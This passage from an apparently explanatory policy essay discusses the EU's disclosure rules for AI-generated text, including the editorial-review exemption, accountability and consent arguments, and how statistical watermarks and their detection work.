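The EU's exemption also lets publishers avoid the penalty by having someone check the text. Readers' aversion to AI could then do some good, because a news site that loses subscribers over a label has a reason to pay an editor to check the facts. Its articles should become more accurate even if readers never learn to interpret the icon. Researchers could detect this benefit by comparing publishers' error rates before and after the rule, but not by showing people finished texts in an experiment.

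The same exemption also gives publishers a reason to claim reviews that never happened. Signatories without existing editorial procedures must name a responsible person and describe their arrangements for review, but the Code does not require them to document each review. An authority may therefore find it hard to prove that nobody read a particular article. It could check a sample of a site's unlabelled AI articles for obvious factual errors, since a site with many such errors has plainly not met the Commission's standard.

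According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it did. A company that watermarks its text may lose users to rivals that don't. Requiring every provider to watermark reduces this disadvantage, which is a strong argument for such a law.

### Accountability, consent and research

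Supporters of disclosure can reply that belief experiments measure only part of its value, because someone also has to be accountable when a false article harms a company or a patient. The EU rule links the exemption to editorial responsibility, and the Commission's guidelines call for the responsible person's or organisation's contact details to be easy to find. Those details help an injured person to complain, even if the label didn't change what readers believed.

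Disclosure also lets people decide what to spend their time on. Someone may not want to read a condolence letter written by AI, or may object to AI books on principle. Readers who avoid labelled content may therefore be using the label as intended. The experiments on avoidance and engagement can't show whether participants chose carefully or hastily. Researchers could ask participants afterwards whether they were glad to have known, and whether they would make the same choice after learning that the text was accurate.

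Disclosure also helps researchers. Without some record of a text's origin, they have difficulty finding out how much public text AI writes, or whether AI text contains more errors than human text on the same subject.

These are good reasons for disclosure, but they do not all require a conspicuous label on every text. A named editor with a working address does more for accountability than an icon. Researchers can use marks that readers never see. Only the argument from choice requires a visible cue that readers notice and understand, because they can't consent to something they have overlooked.

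### Machine-readable marks

Hidden marks let software detect AI text without influencing readers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. Anthropic's watermark adds no hidden characters. In Uuk's (2026) account of the debate in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, a watermark slightly influences the model's choice of words, and a detector then estimates how likely the model is to have been involved. The mark does not identify the user or the conversation.

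A simplified scheme shows how this can work. At each step, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two equal groups, and the model slightly favours one of them. Ordinary text would contain about 50% favoured tokens. If a text of n tokens contains k favoured ones, the detector calculates

z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose 65% of the tokens in a watermarked text are favoured. With 200 tokens, k is 130 and z is 4.2, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in 50,000 times. With only 50 tokens, z is about 2.1, which unmarked text would reach about once in 60 times. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens without using the key, the expected share of favoured tokens falls to 57.5% and z falls to about 2.1.

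This is why the Code exempts very short text, which it currently defines as fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The exemption is important for social media. The policy messages in the persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues were about 100 words, and headlines are far shorter, so the Code would not require a watermark in either. Unlike a visible label, a watermark in longer text survives copying and pasting. The Code also requires digitally signed metadata for text inside a PDF or Word file, but plain text can't carry metadata.

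A detected watermark is weak evidence of how much of a text a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could carry the mark because Claude tidied or translated it. The EU does not require marks for grammar correction or translation, but a watermark built into a model may still appear in that output. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes a similar point in its title. A teacher or employer who treats a positive result as proof that AI wrote the text could do serious harm.

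A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short to mark reliably, it may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or a second model may have rewritten it. Machine-readable marks avoid the problem of how readers react, but the people most likely to evade them by rewriting are those who want to deceive.

Publishers can't use a watermark to satisfy the duty to inform readers, because the European Commission expects people to be able to see the disclosure on text without a technical tool. Ordinary readers may also be unable to check plain text for a watermark, because the Code allows providers to restrict detection to verified expert users. Providers may do this because watermarks are less reliable in short passages.

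The marks are most useful to platforms, fact-checkers and researchers. A platform could use them to find networks of accounts that post machine-written text, and a fact-checker could use them as one clue to where a rumour began. Researchers with access to several providers' detectors could estimate what share of true articles and what share of false ones contain AI text, if they allow for text the detectors miss. But if a platform turns the detection into a visible "AI-generated" label, readers will react to it as they do to any other such label.
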